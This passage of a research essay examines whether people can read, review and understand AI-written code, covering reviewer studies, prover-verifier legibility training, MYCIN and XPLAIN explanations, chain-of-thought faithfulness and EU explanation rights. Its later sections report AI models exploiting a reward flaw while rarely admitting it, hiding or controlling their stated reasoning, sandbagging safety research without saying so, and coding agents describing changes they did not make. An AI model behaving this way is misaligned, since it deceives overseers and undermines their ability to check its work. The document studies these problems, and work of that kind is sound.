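Generated code compares well with human code in line-by-line readability. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) scored the readability of code that language models and people had written for the same tasks. On tasks from real software projects, every model's code had a higher average score than the human code, and it scored higher in between 51% and 65% of the comparisons. The advantage was less clear on LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. In *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024), developers rated tests that a model had tidied up about as readable as tests written by people.

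*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) used SonarQube, a tool that looks for likely faults and awkward structure, to compare generated and human-written Python solutions to problems at three levels of difficulty. Overall, the generated solutions had fewer bugs and would have taken less effort to fix, but on the hardest problems they sometimes had structural flaws that the human solutions lacked.

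Readers also disagree about which code is readable. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) gives an example in which a model revised code to satisfy three users, but a fourth still wanted it clearer. Names, comments and branching affect beginners and experts differently, so an average readability score may not reflect any one reader's experience.

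These results make it unlikely that generated code is generally harder to follow than human code. They don't show that people can navigate half a million lines of it, because the comparisons used separate pieces of code. A readability score also doesn't measure whether code is correct, so the refund function would score the same with `<` as with `<=`.

### What reviewers find

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers could find faults in short Java programs. Each participant wrote one program alone, wrote another with help from a language model, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four faults in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The faults were small changes, such as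 a number that was off by one or a plus changed to a minus. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for faults.

| Code | Planted faults found | Average time spent looking | Share of marked lines that were not faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

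The last row is closest to ordinary code review, where the reader did not write the code. A language model wrote the ready-made solutions to two of the three tasks. Participants had a description of what the code should do and only one method to examine, but they missed a third of the faults.

The difference between the first two rows is less certain, because it was only just statistically significant in the study's main measure, the time per fault found. Memory accounted for part of it: participants said they remembered the original line for 59% of the faults they found in their own code, but for 34% in code they had written with the model. The model also saved them about ten minutes of programming, much more than the half minute it added to the search. But ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one said they moved on once the tests passed and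 left any problems for later.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of understanding. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game related to noughts and crosses. Some students used a coding agent that edited their files directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less, and students whose agent had written simpler code tended to understand more.

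The students answered most of these questions without seeing their code, so the test measured memory as well as comprehension. The one kind of question on which the agent's users did not do clearly worse showed them a piece of their code and asked how a particular change to it would affect the website's behavior. That is close to asking what a system would do in other cases, and the result suggests that people who have forgotten their code, or never knew it, can still work some things out when they look at it.

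People who can read code may still not review it carefully. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted faults. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty pieces, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment partway through the study. A note that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings, but they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author had a junior job title. This effect was small, but it means the ratings didn't depend only on the code.

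In other groups, an AI label makes a difference. Khojah and colleagues told their participants that a model had written certain passages, although people had written all the code. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by as much as 60% for one complicated 25-line passage. But the length of their eye jumps, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues had 125 people choose between two fixes that language models had written for a security flaw, then told them, falsely, that a person had written one. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, though they had no technical reason to.

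AI help with code review has had mixed results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received a model's review found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and saved no time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in late 2024 in which reviews took 5.5% longer when reviewers were shown AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The delay disappeared when the fixes were collapsed by default for reviewers.

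Reviewers seem to be responding to the extra code by changing what they look for. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. If reviewers leave details to tools, they will stop looking for faults such as a `<` that should be `<=` in a 30-day limit, so somebody has to make sure that a test covers day 30.

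Three of the study's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and only 9% of the people they invited responded. Other surveys deserve less weight. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo, which sells a product for finding the causes of software faults, commissioned that survey. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that reviewers need tools that flag lines to distrust. JetBrains sells tools for programmers, and its study with Lund University involved 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 people.

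There is little direct evidence on over-reliance. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well, but they chose how to work themselves, so the reliance may not have been the cause. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically as subjects for future controlled studies.

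### Whether generated code will stay readable

Generated code may be readable today only because models learned from code that people wrote. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit compares code generation to chess and Go, where programs first imitated human players and then, by playing against themselves, found moves that grandmasters struggle to explain. Shavit expects code to lose its tidy names and structure in the same way when models train to optimise it. Programs would become "algorithmic objects" that people can test but whose workings they mostly can't understand, and computer science would resemble a natural science.

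An OpenAI experiment shows how AI-written code could become hard to read, although it used school mathematics instead of code. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those it had written before this training.

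Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the model for solutions that a weaker model could check. The stronger model, called the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how convincing they were. The prover had two roles. In its helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role it tried to write convincing wrong ones. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions of both kinds, so that it became harder to fool. The reward that worked best was

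R = c × h × V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch of solutions. The value of c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. When a solution is more convincing than average, a helpful prover therefore gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong. The prover loses a point for any unconvincing solution.

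As the rounds went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions from before this training, and more of them were correct. But the prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax". The method also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier was far too small, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

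Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the answer right, and a translator to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check while keeping the same answer. On their test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the text became shorter and better organised.

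A translation of this kind can show that an answer is right without showing how the solver found it, which might be enough for code. If one model wrote a fast but unreadable program and a second model rewrote it clearly, developers could run the clear version, or run the fast one after proving that both always give the same result.

These experiments make Shavit's prediction plausible for models trained only on whether their code works and how fast it runs. They also show that developers can reward clarity if they accept the trade-offs, so unreadable code would be partly a choice. Shavit sees less need to reward clarity, because the AI that wrote a program can always analyse or change it later. But that model may no longer be available, and its account of the program may be wrong.

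### Which code needs a reader

Some companies have decided that people should not read the code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which maintains a version of Linux, and from OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every change.

Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, takes a position between these. Every change needs some review and a person who is answerable for releasing it, but carefully reading every line is no longer the only way to review it. Osmani expects each industry to stop reading most of its code once it has another good reason to trust that code. How soon depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. By this standard, the shop could use the refund function without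 anyone reading its code. The shop can easily run it for every day from 0 to 90, and if a mistake gets through, it can pay the customer the missing £40. Code that permanently deletes customers' records is different because the shop can't recover records deleted by mistake.

Osmani also explains why a machine that finds bugs can't fully replace a human reviewer. When Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments in 2013, only 14% were about defects. In other comments, reviewers taught colleagues, shared context or suggested a better approach. Newman and colleagues asked developers whether review had become less useful for learning new ways of coding. Half said it had, and 28% disagreed.

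Automated review doesn't catch every bug either. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Even a third would have been a real gain, because all of those bugs had reached users. But Anthropic sells such reviews, so it has an interest in a favorable figure.

Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand, and that an AI can't be held to account because it suffers no consequences. But Ewerlöf thinks people needn't read some kinds of software, including personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check. For everything else, Ewerlöf says the time worth spending on the code depends on how much harm a failure could do and how quickly people would notice and contain it, which is close to Osmani's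 test. They differ over software for hospitals, banks and aircraft, where Ewerlöf wants an owner who understands the code and Osmani would accept other evidence if it were good enough. A proof that covers every input could be such evidence, but only for the property in its specification.

A different objection is that unread code gets worse over time. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, says that projects built on such code become impossible to maintain, and that the damage takes months or years to show. Nedelcu argues that models don't learn what makes code easy to maintain because training needs a reward that developers can measure immediately.

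*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested part of this claim in an experiment with 151 participants, almost all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended this code without AI, and the researchers found no systematic difference between code written with the assistant and code written without it. CodeScene, which took part in the study, sells tools for measuring code quality and might have benefited more from the opposite result. The experiment counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is hard to maintain from the start. But it covered only one round of changes to code that developers had worked on themselves, so it can't show what happens after two years of changes that nobody reads.

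### Smaller changes and clearer structure

Overloaded reviewers are usually advised to ask for smaller changes, and seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed already ask the model for less code at a time. The advice is sensible, but no experiment described here varied the size of a change and counted the faults that readers missed. The support comes from older studies of review and from developers' reports, such as those in Newman and colleagues' survey, that the size and number of changes add to the burden.

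Splitting the code into smaller changes doesn't reduce the total amount to read. If an agent delivers 535,000 lines in pieces of 400, a reviewer has about 1,338 pieces to read, at about an hour each. Smaller changes help only if they make people read better or if the team slows the agent down.

A small change can also break a rule that appears nowhere in the changed lines. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes a hypothetical application in which all requests to the database must pass through one module. Someone asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue, and the agent adds a few lines that query the database directly. The program gets faster and passes its tests, and the changed lines look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the rule.

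Eagon Meng and Daniel Jackson of MIT propose restructuring the software instead. In *What You See Is What It Does* (2025), they call software illegible if its code doesn't correspond directly to the behaviour people observe. In an ordinary shop program, for example, the code that handles a return might be scattered among the code for refunds, stock and email. Meng and Jackson build a program from "concepts" (independent services that never refer to one another) and "synchronisations" (short rules that connect them). In the shop, one synchronisation might be the rule that when the returns concept accepts an item, the payments concept refunds the customer and the email concept notifies them.

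The owner could then find out what happens after a return by reading the rules that mention returns, without opening the code for payments. An agent adding a loyalty bonus would write a new rule without changing the existing ones, so the reviewer would have little to read. Meng and Jackson tried the structure on RealWorld, a standard example of a web application, and argue that language models can easily write such rules.

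That case study shows that people can build software this way, but it doesn't measure whether readers find more faults or find them sooner. The structure itself also has limits. One rule can trigger another, so a program with hundreds of rules could be hard to predict even if each is clear. Reading the rules also doesn't reveal a mistake inside a concept. The rule about accepted returns would look correct even while the returns concept still treated day 30 as late.

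### Explanations that people can check

Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, argues that code can be however obscure, provided an AI can explain it to a person. Huntley's example is a deliberately obscure function in Haskell, a language that many programmers find difficult. According to the accompanying explanation, the function sorts the letters of a text alphabetically by reversing the text and then repeatedly swapping neighbouring letters until no letters move. The explanation also includes a Python version with helpful names and comments.

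This is a post-hoc explanation, and anyone can test it by running the function. For "cat" the function returns "act", as explained. For "aB" it returns "Ba", although A comes before B in the alphabet. Haskell compares characters by their numerical codes, and all English capital letters have lower codes than the lowercase ones. The explanation is therefore right for lowercase words but wrong for some words that mix capital and lowercase letters.

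The Python version contains another slip. According to a comment, one of its functions reports whether anything moved, and the code stores the result as `moved`. But the function returns "true" when nothing has moved. The program still sorts correctly because the code that uses the final result treats "true" as "finished". Someone who trusted the name while changing the program could easily get the meaning backwards.

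People can also test an explanation of a neural network on chosen inputs and see whether it predicts the right outputs. Checking its account of the steps in between is much harder. If the explanation is that the network first counts the days and then uses the price, there is usually no readable part of the network to compare that with. In the Haskell function, a reader can find the lines that reverse the text and the lines that swap the letters, and confirm that the explanation describes both steps correctly.

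This advantage depends on people making the comparison. Huntley's approach gives them less reason to, since its appeal is that they no longer have to read the original. The code also has to be clear enough to compare. If a program were as impenetrable as the ones Shavit expects, an explanation of it would be little easier to check than an explanation of a network, except by running the program.

Explanations also don't guarantee understanding. The agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment summarised what it had done and let students accept or reject each edit, but its users still understood their code less well than students who had written most of theirs. In the apartment experiments, seeing the whole formula didn't help people notice the model's mistakes. It is more promising to use an explanation to find a claim specific enough to test, such as that the program never pays a refund after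 day 60. The owner can check that claim by running the program on later days, or ask for a proof, without reading the other half a million lines.

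## Why the program was written as it was

Under the corrected refund function, a customer who returns an £80 kettle on day 45 gets £40. If the customer asks why, the owner can answer that day 45 falls between the limit for a full refund and the limit for half, so the function halved the price. Anyone who can read the function's six lines can work out this explanation. But the customer may mean that half is unfair and want a justification, such as that the shop can resell a six-week-old kettle only at a discount. The owner may also wonder what caused the model to write 30 when it could have written 14. The number may have come from the owner's request, from refund policies in the model's training data, or from some aim the model was pursuing.

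A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. Thirty days may be a good limit because the shop's supplier accepts returns for that long, even if the model had no information about the supplier and wrote 30 because many shops use that limit. The owner may know where the number came from and still have no good reason to keep it. DARPA's first question, "Why did you do that?", could mean any of the three.

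Readers can learn from the code alone how a program produced its result, but not why the program was written as it was. People who built AI systems from readable rules ran into this limit decades before language models could write programs.

### How MYCIN explained its questions

An expert system is a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised doctors in the 1970s on treating infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question it during a consultation.

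At one point MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types "WHY", the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists the facts already established, such as the organism being rod-shaped, and displays the rule it is checking. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (weighted 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second "WHY" moves up a level, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also type "HOW" to ask where an established fact came from. MYCIN names the rule that produced one fact and replies "You said so" about another, which the doctor had typed in earlier.

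MYCIN could explain its conclusions because it kept a record of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether they succeeded. The rules were built from only 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. The explanations were faithful because they reproduced the rules that had led to the conclusion. According to Tong's *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, almost all commercial tools for building expert systems adopted this kind of explanation.

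But a doctor who wants to know what hospitals have to do with Enterobacteriaceae will not find out by typing "WHY" again. Scott and colleagues said that printing a rule is enough if it adequately shows why the program took an action, but this rule doesn't show why anyone should believe it. Clancey, a coauthor of that account of MYCIN, later argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that such rules condense knowledge about diseases, and that people can support them only by appealing to that deeper knowledge, which MYCIN's rules left out.

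### XPLAIN and the record of a program's design

William Swartout found the same problem in a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but slightly too much is poisonous. In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to use the program and say their questions aloud. One of them looked at a recommendation and asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

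The program could already translate its own code into English. If the calcium in a patient's blood was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it would report that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. A doctor could learn from this report what the program did about calcium, but not how calcium relates to digitalis. Swartout (1981) argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that no translation of the code could supply the reason. The programmer had used knowledge of that reason to write the program, but the program could run without it, just as people can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

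Swartout's remedy was a system called XPLAIN, in which a computer wrote the program and kept a record of how it had done so. It worked as follows:

1. People supplied a set of facts about causes. For example, low potassium, high calcium and digitalis itself all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
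2. They also supplied general principles about what to do. According to one principle, if something found in a patient causes a danger that the drug also causes, the patient should get less of the drug.
3. An automatic programmer started with the goal "administer digitalis" and divided it into narrower goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning.
4. For each goal, it looked for a principle that served the goal and matched the facts. The principle about dangers matched both low potassium and high calcium, so the automatic programmer created two new goals, each to check for one of these and reduce the dose if it was present.
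5. It repeated this until only basic operations were left, such as multiplying two numbers. These operations were the program, and the tree of goals above them was the record.

When a doctor asked why the program requested the potassium level, XPLAIN found the current step in the tree and looked up the goal and the principle behind it. It generated the answer that the program was anticipating poisoning, that low potassium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, and that the program would therefore reduce the dose if potassium was low. This answer gives a reason for reducing the dose but not for the size of the reduction. XPLAIN could leave record-keeping steps out of its explanations because the principles marked them.

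Writing reasons down also makes it easier to notice a bad one. The original program reduced the dose for patients with an underactive thyroid because it treated the condition, like high calcium, as something that increases sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout later decided that this was the wrong reason for both thyroid function and advanced age, which tend to slow the kidneys' removal of the drug. The thyroid and calcium checks look alike in the original code because each sets a factor that lowers the dose, and the code doesn't record their different reasons for doing so.

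To support the claim that the explanations were better, Swartout compared sample dialogues, which is weaker evidence than a trial with doctors would have been. People also had to write out the medical facts and principles in a form the automatic programmer could use. Swartout first planned to write the design records by hand, fearing that automatic programming would be too difficult. But the two tasks needed much the same knowledge, and Swartout came to suspect that a system able to explain a program from real understanding would have most of what it needed to write that program.

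*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) defines a justification as an explanation of why a system's actions are reasonable given the principles of its field. In the XPLAIN system, the justification for a piece of code was also its cause. The automatic programmer had produced the potassium check by applying the principle about dangers, so citing that principle also explained accurately where the check came from. The principle could still have been medically wrong, but it could not have been made up afterwards to justify the check.

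### What coding agents leave behind

Language models have solved the half of the problem Swartout expected to be hard. They write programs without anyone first listing facts and principles for them, but they don't leave a record like XPLAIN's. An owner who wants to know where the 30 came from has to look at the request, the specification if there is one, the agent's description of its change, and its stated reasoning.

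The owner's request explains the thirty-day refund limit if the owner asked for thirty days, but not if the owner asked only for "a fair refund policy". A specification usually repeats the number without giving a reason, because a proof or a test needs only the number. People can add a reason to either document, such as "thirty days, because the supplier takes goods back for that long". Anyone who later wants to change the limit can then read the reason, provided that somebody keeps the document with the code.

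When an agent submits a change for review, it usually writes a description of what it has done. Swartout used the term "canned text" for explanations that someone writes and stores alongside a program. He pointed out that people can change the text and the code independently, so it is hard to guarantee that they agree. In 2026, Jingzhi Gong and colleagues examined 23,247 changes proposed by five coding agents and found a serious mismatch between the description and the code in 1.7%. The most common kind was a description of something the agent had not done.

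That is a low rate, and a reviewer can catch such a mismatch by comparing the description with the code. But this only checks what changed, and the description can still be wrong about why. Suppose the agent writes, "Limit full refunds to 30 days to reduce fraud." The reviewer can confirm the limit in a few seconds but can't confirm the reason, because the code would look the same if fraud had played no part in the choice.

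Pelleriti and colleagues found that a model rarely writes the same program twice when given the same prompt, so some details may have no specific reason. If the owner repeated the request for a fair policy and got limits of 14, 28 and 30 days, the 30 in the shop's function would be partly due to chance, and any explanation of why the model chose it would be misleading.

The owner could also investigate causes by changing one phrase in the request, running the model many times with each version, and seeing whether the limit in the program changes. If the limit usually falls to 14 when the request mentions a small shop with little storage, that phrase makes a difference. This is like changing one line of the program and running it again, but it is slower and less conclusive because the model's output varies even when the request stays the same. It also requires access to the same version of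 the model.

### How faithful stated reasoning is

A model's stated reasoning comes closest to XPLAIN's record, because the model writes it before or during its work on the code. If the reasoning includes "most shops allow 30 days, so I'll use that", the owner has an explanation for the 30-day limit. That explanation is reliable only to the extent that the program follows from the reasoning. XPLAIN's code was derived from the goals in its record, but a model can write one thing in its reasoning and do another, or leave out the factor that most influenced the code.

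Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models, all now old and two of them small, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts judged whether each piece reflected how the model had reached its answer:

| | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
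| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts judged about a third of the texts unfaithful, including nearly a quarter of those that led to right answers. So a right answer is weak evidence that the text shows how the model reached it. Almost half of the wrong answers came with texts that the experts judged faithful, and these could help someone find the mistake.

These labels have an important weakness, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody could observe what happened inside the models, so the experts relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps or arguments that seemed to start from the answer. They would probably have labeled a smooth but entirely false account as faithful. The experts agreed closely with each other, but they could agree about how a text looked and still be wrong about the process that produced it.

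Shen and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find the texts that the experts had judged unfaithful. The best method overall used another language model as a judge. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, it scored between 68 and 79 for reasoning from Llama 3.1, the weakest of the models, but only between 42 and 55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models produce more convincing unfaithful reasoning. That may explain part of the difference, but random guessing also scored lower on Gemini's texts, as it would if fewer of them were unfaithful, so part of the difference is probably due to unfaithful texts being rarer.

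Researchers can check a model's stated reasoning without relying on appearances by controlling one of the causes of its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had very likely influenced it, and its reasoning ought to have mentioned this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. They exploited it almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

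This is stronger evidence than the experts' labels, because the researchers knew what had influenced the answer. But it doesn't show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary work. A hint is easy to use without written steps, whereas a long program may require a model to write down intermediate results and rely on them.

That protection may be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when told to. An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that the ability to reason silently closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. If so, this ability may keep growing as developers build better models, even if nobody intends it.

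The owner often doesn't need to know what led the model to write the code as it did. If the reasoning includes the claim that the supplier accepts returns for thirty days, the owner can call the supplier to check. If the claim is true, it justifies the limit whether or not it influenced the model. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore a smaller problem for someone deciding whether to keep a line of code than for someone deciding whether to trust the model that wrote it.

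The reasons a model wrote a program as it did matter more when the owner has to predict what the model will do next, or suspects that the model didn't try to do the job well. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. A reader can see that a program is weak, but the same program could come from a model that couldn't do better or from one that held back.

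### What programmers wanted to know

Many of the questions programmers have about code generators are not about a particular line or why the model wrote what it did. In 2022, Jiao Sun and colleagues held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, who looked at real examples of three uses of generative models: writing code from a description, translating code between programming languages, and completing code as a programmer types. The engineers wrote down what they would want explained.

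The programmers' questions fell into 11 categories. Some were about why the model had produced a certain output. Others were practical, such as what kinds of input the system could handle, how good its code was, and how to change a request to get a better result. The question about changing a request is partly about causes, but a programmer asks it to use the tool and would accept an answer that worked even if it revealed little about the model.

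Sun and colleagues proposed four features in response. Two were documentation of the system and a way to see how other people had used it. The other two, which applied to individual outputs, marked the code about which the model was least certain and showed which parts of the input it had given most attention to while writing a given part of the output. Marking uncertain code could direct a reviewer to a line like `days < 30`, but only if the model was uncertain there, and a model can be confident about a mistake. A display of attention has a limit similar to that of a saliency map, since it may show that the model drew on the words "within 30 days" without showing how it interpreted them.

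The workshops took place before coding agents could work for hours on their own, when programmers mostly accepted or rejected short suggestions. People who now receive thousands of lines at once may care more about why an agent chose a design. The range of questions is still evidence that "explain the code" can mean many things, even to readers in the same profession.

### What a person can demand under EU law

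People affected by an automated decision usually have no access to the program and may not be able to read it. European courts have had to decide what such people are entitled to know. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment that CK could not be expected to pay.

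The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it supplied also showed CK to have very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

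The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. It also held that a company can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation is meant to let a person contest the decision, and most people can't do that with a formula they don't understand. Kroll and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about publishing source code.

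The judgment doesn't count against readable code as such. An engineer might have learned everything about CK's score from the expert's list, but the list would not have answered CK's question, which was different from an engineer's. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and a short program makes that easy. For the kettle, the explanation could be "If you had returned it by day 30, you would have received £80."

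The words "actually applied" also bear on Rudin's question of whether such an explanation has to be faithful. After this judgment, a plausible explanation of a score would not meet the requirement if the company had calculated the score in some other way. A company with an opaque network may find it hard to be sure that its explanation passes, and the Court held that complexity is no excuse for failing to provide one. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

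The Court was mainly concerned with how the company reached the result. An explanation could meet the Court's standard without showing that it is reasonable to judge someone's reliability by, say, their address. The person can use the explanation to raise that objection, but the company can explain its procedure without having a convincing answer.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, headed *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, creates a second right. It applies when a decision is based on the output of a high-risk AI system in one of the fields the Act lists, has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and in that person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system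 rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so a case like CK's could fall under both laws, though a decision about a kettle refund almost certainly would not.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act as first adopted, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 86*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing sections 1 to 3 of its third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The other provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a company could argue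 that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until December 2027. A court may have to settle this.

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs, a definition that Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. If a bank has a model write a fixed scoring program and then runs the program without the model, the bank could argue that the program only applies set rules and infers nothing, so the decision involved no AI system. The data protection right would be harder to avoid, because it covers significant decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not they involve AI.

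### Law written as code that explains its conclusions

A formula is not enough for people like CK because someone still has to turn it into an explanation. An Australian project called DataLex tries to remove that step by writing rules in code that is close to English and generating the explanations from that code. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf develop DataLex at a free online library of Australian law and describe it in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)* (2022). "Rules as code" means writing legislation in a form that computers can process.

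DataLex's language, yscript, has almost none of the symbols used in most programming languages, and is meant to let lawyers write code without help from programmers. Each rule in the code corresponds as closely as possible to one provision of the Act. Section 114 of Australia's Patents Act, for example, applies if three conditions hold, and the first depends on whether someone has amended a "complete specification", the document that describes an invention. The code has the same structure, so a lawyer can compare it with the Act provision by provision.

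The program asks the user a series of questions, and the user can interrupt at any point. If they ask why the program is asking about an amendment, it replies that the answer decides whether the first condition holds, which helps decide whether section 114 applies. They can also ask how it reached a conclusion, withdraw an earlier answer and have the program ask again, or select "What if?" to see where a hypothetical answer would lead. This last option gives the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested for CK. At the end, the program produces a report that explains how its conclusions follow from the user's answers.

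The program generates these explanations from the rules while it runs, so they can't become inconsistent with the code as comments and change descriptions can. Mowbray and colleagues give examples of the features but report no tests of whether members of the public understand them. Reports on complicated Acts can also be long, so someone might still have to shorten them to meet the Court's demand for a concise explanation.

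Like MYCIN, DataLex answers "Why?" and "How?" by reciting the rules it is using. Mowbray and colleagues maintain that rules which also work as code "inherently incorporate their own explanation and justification". For an official, this is largely right, so Swartout's objection does not apply in full. A doctor needs a medical reason to reduce a dose, and a rule in a program isn't one. But an official who refuses an application usually needs to show that the law requires it, and the section of the Act is the reason a tribunal would ask for. DataLex also links its explanations to the legislation and court decisions, so the user can check that the section exists and see how judges have read it.

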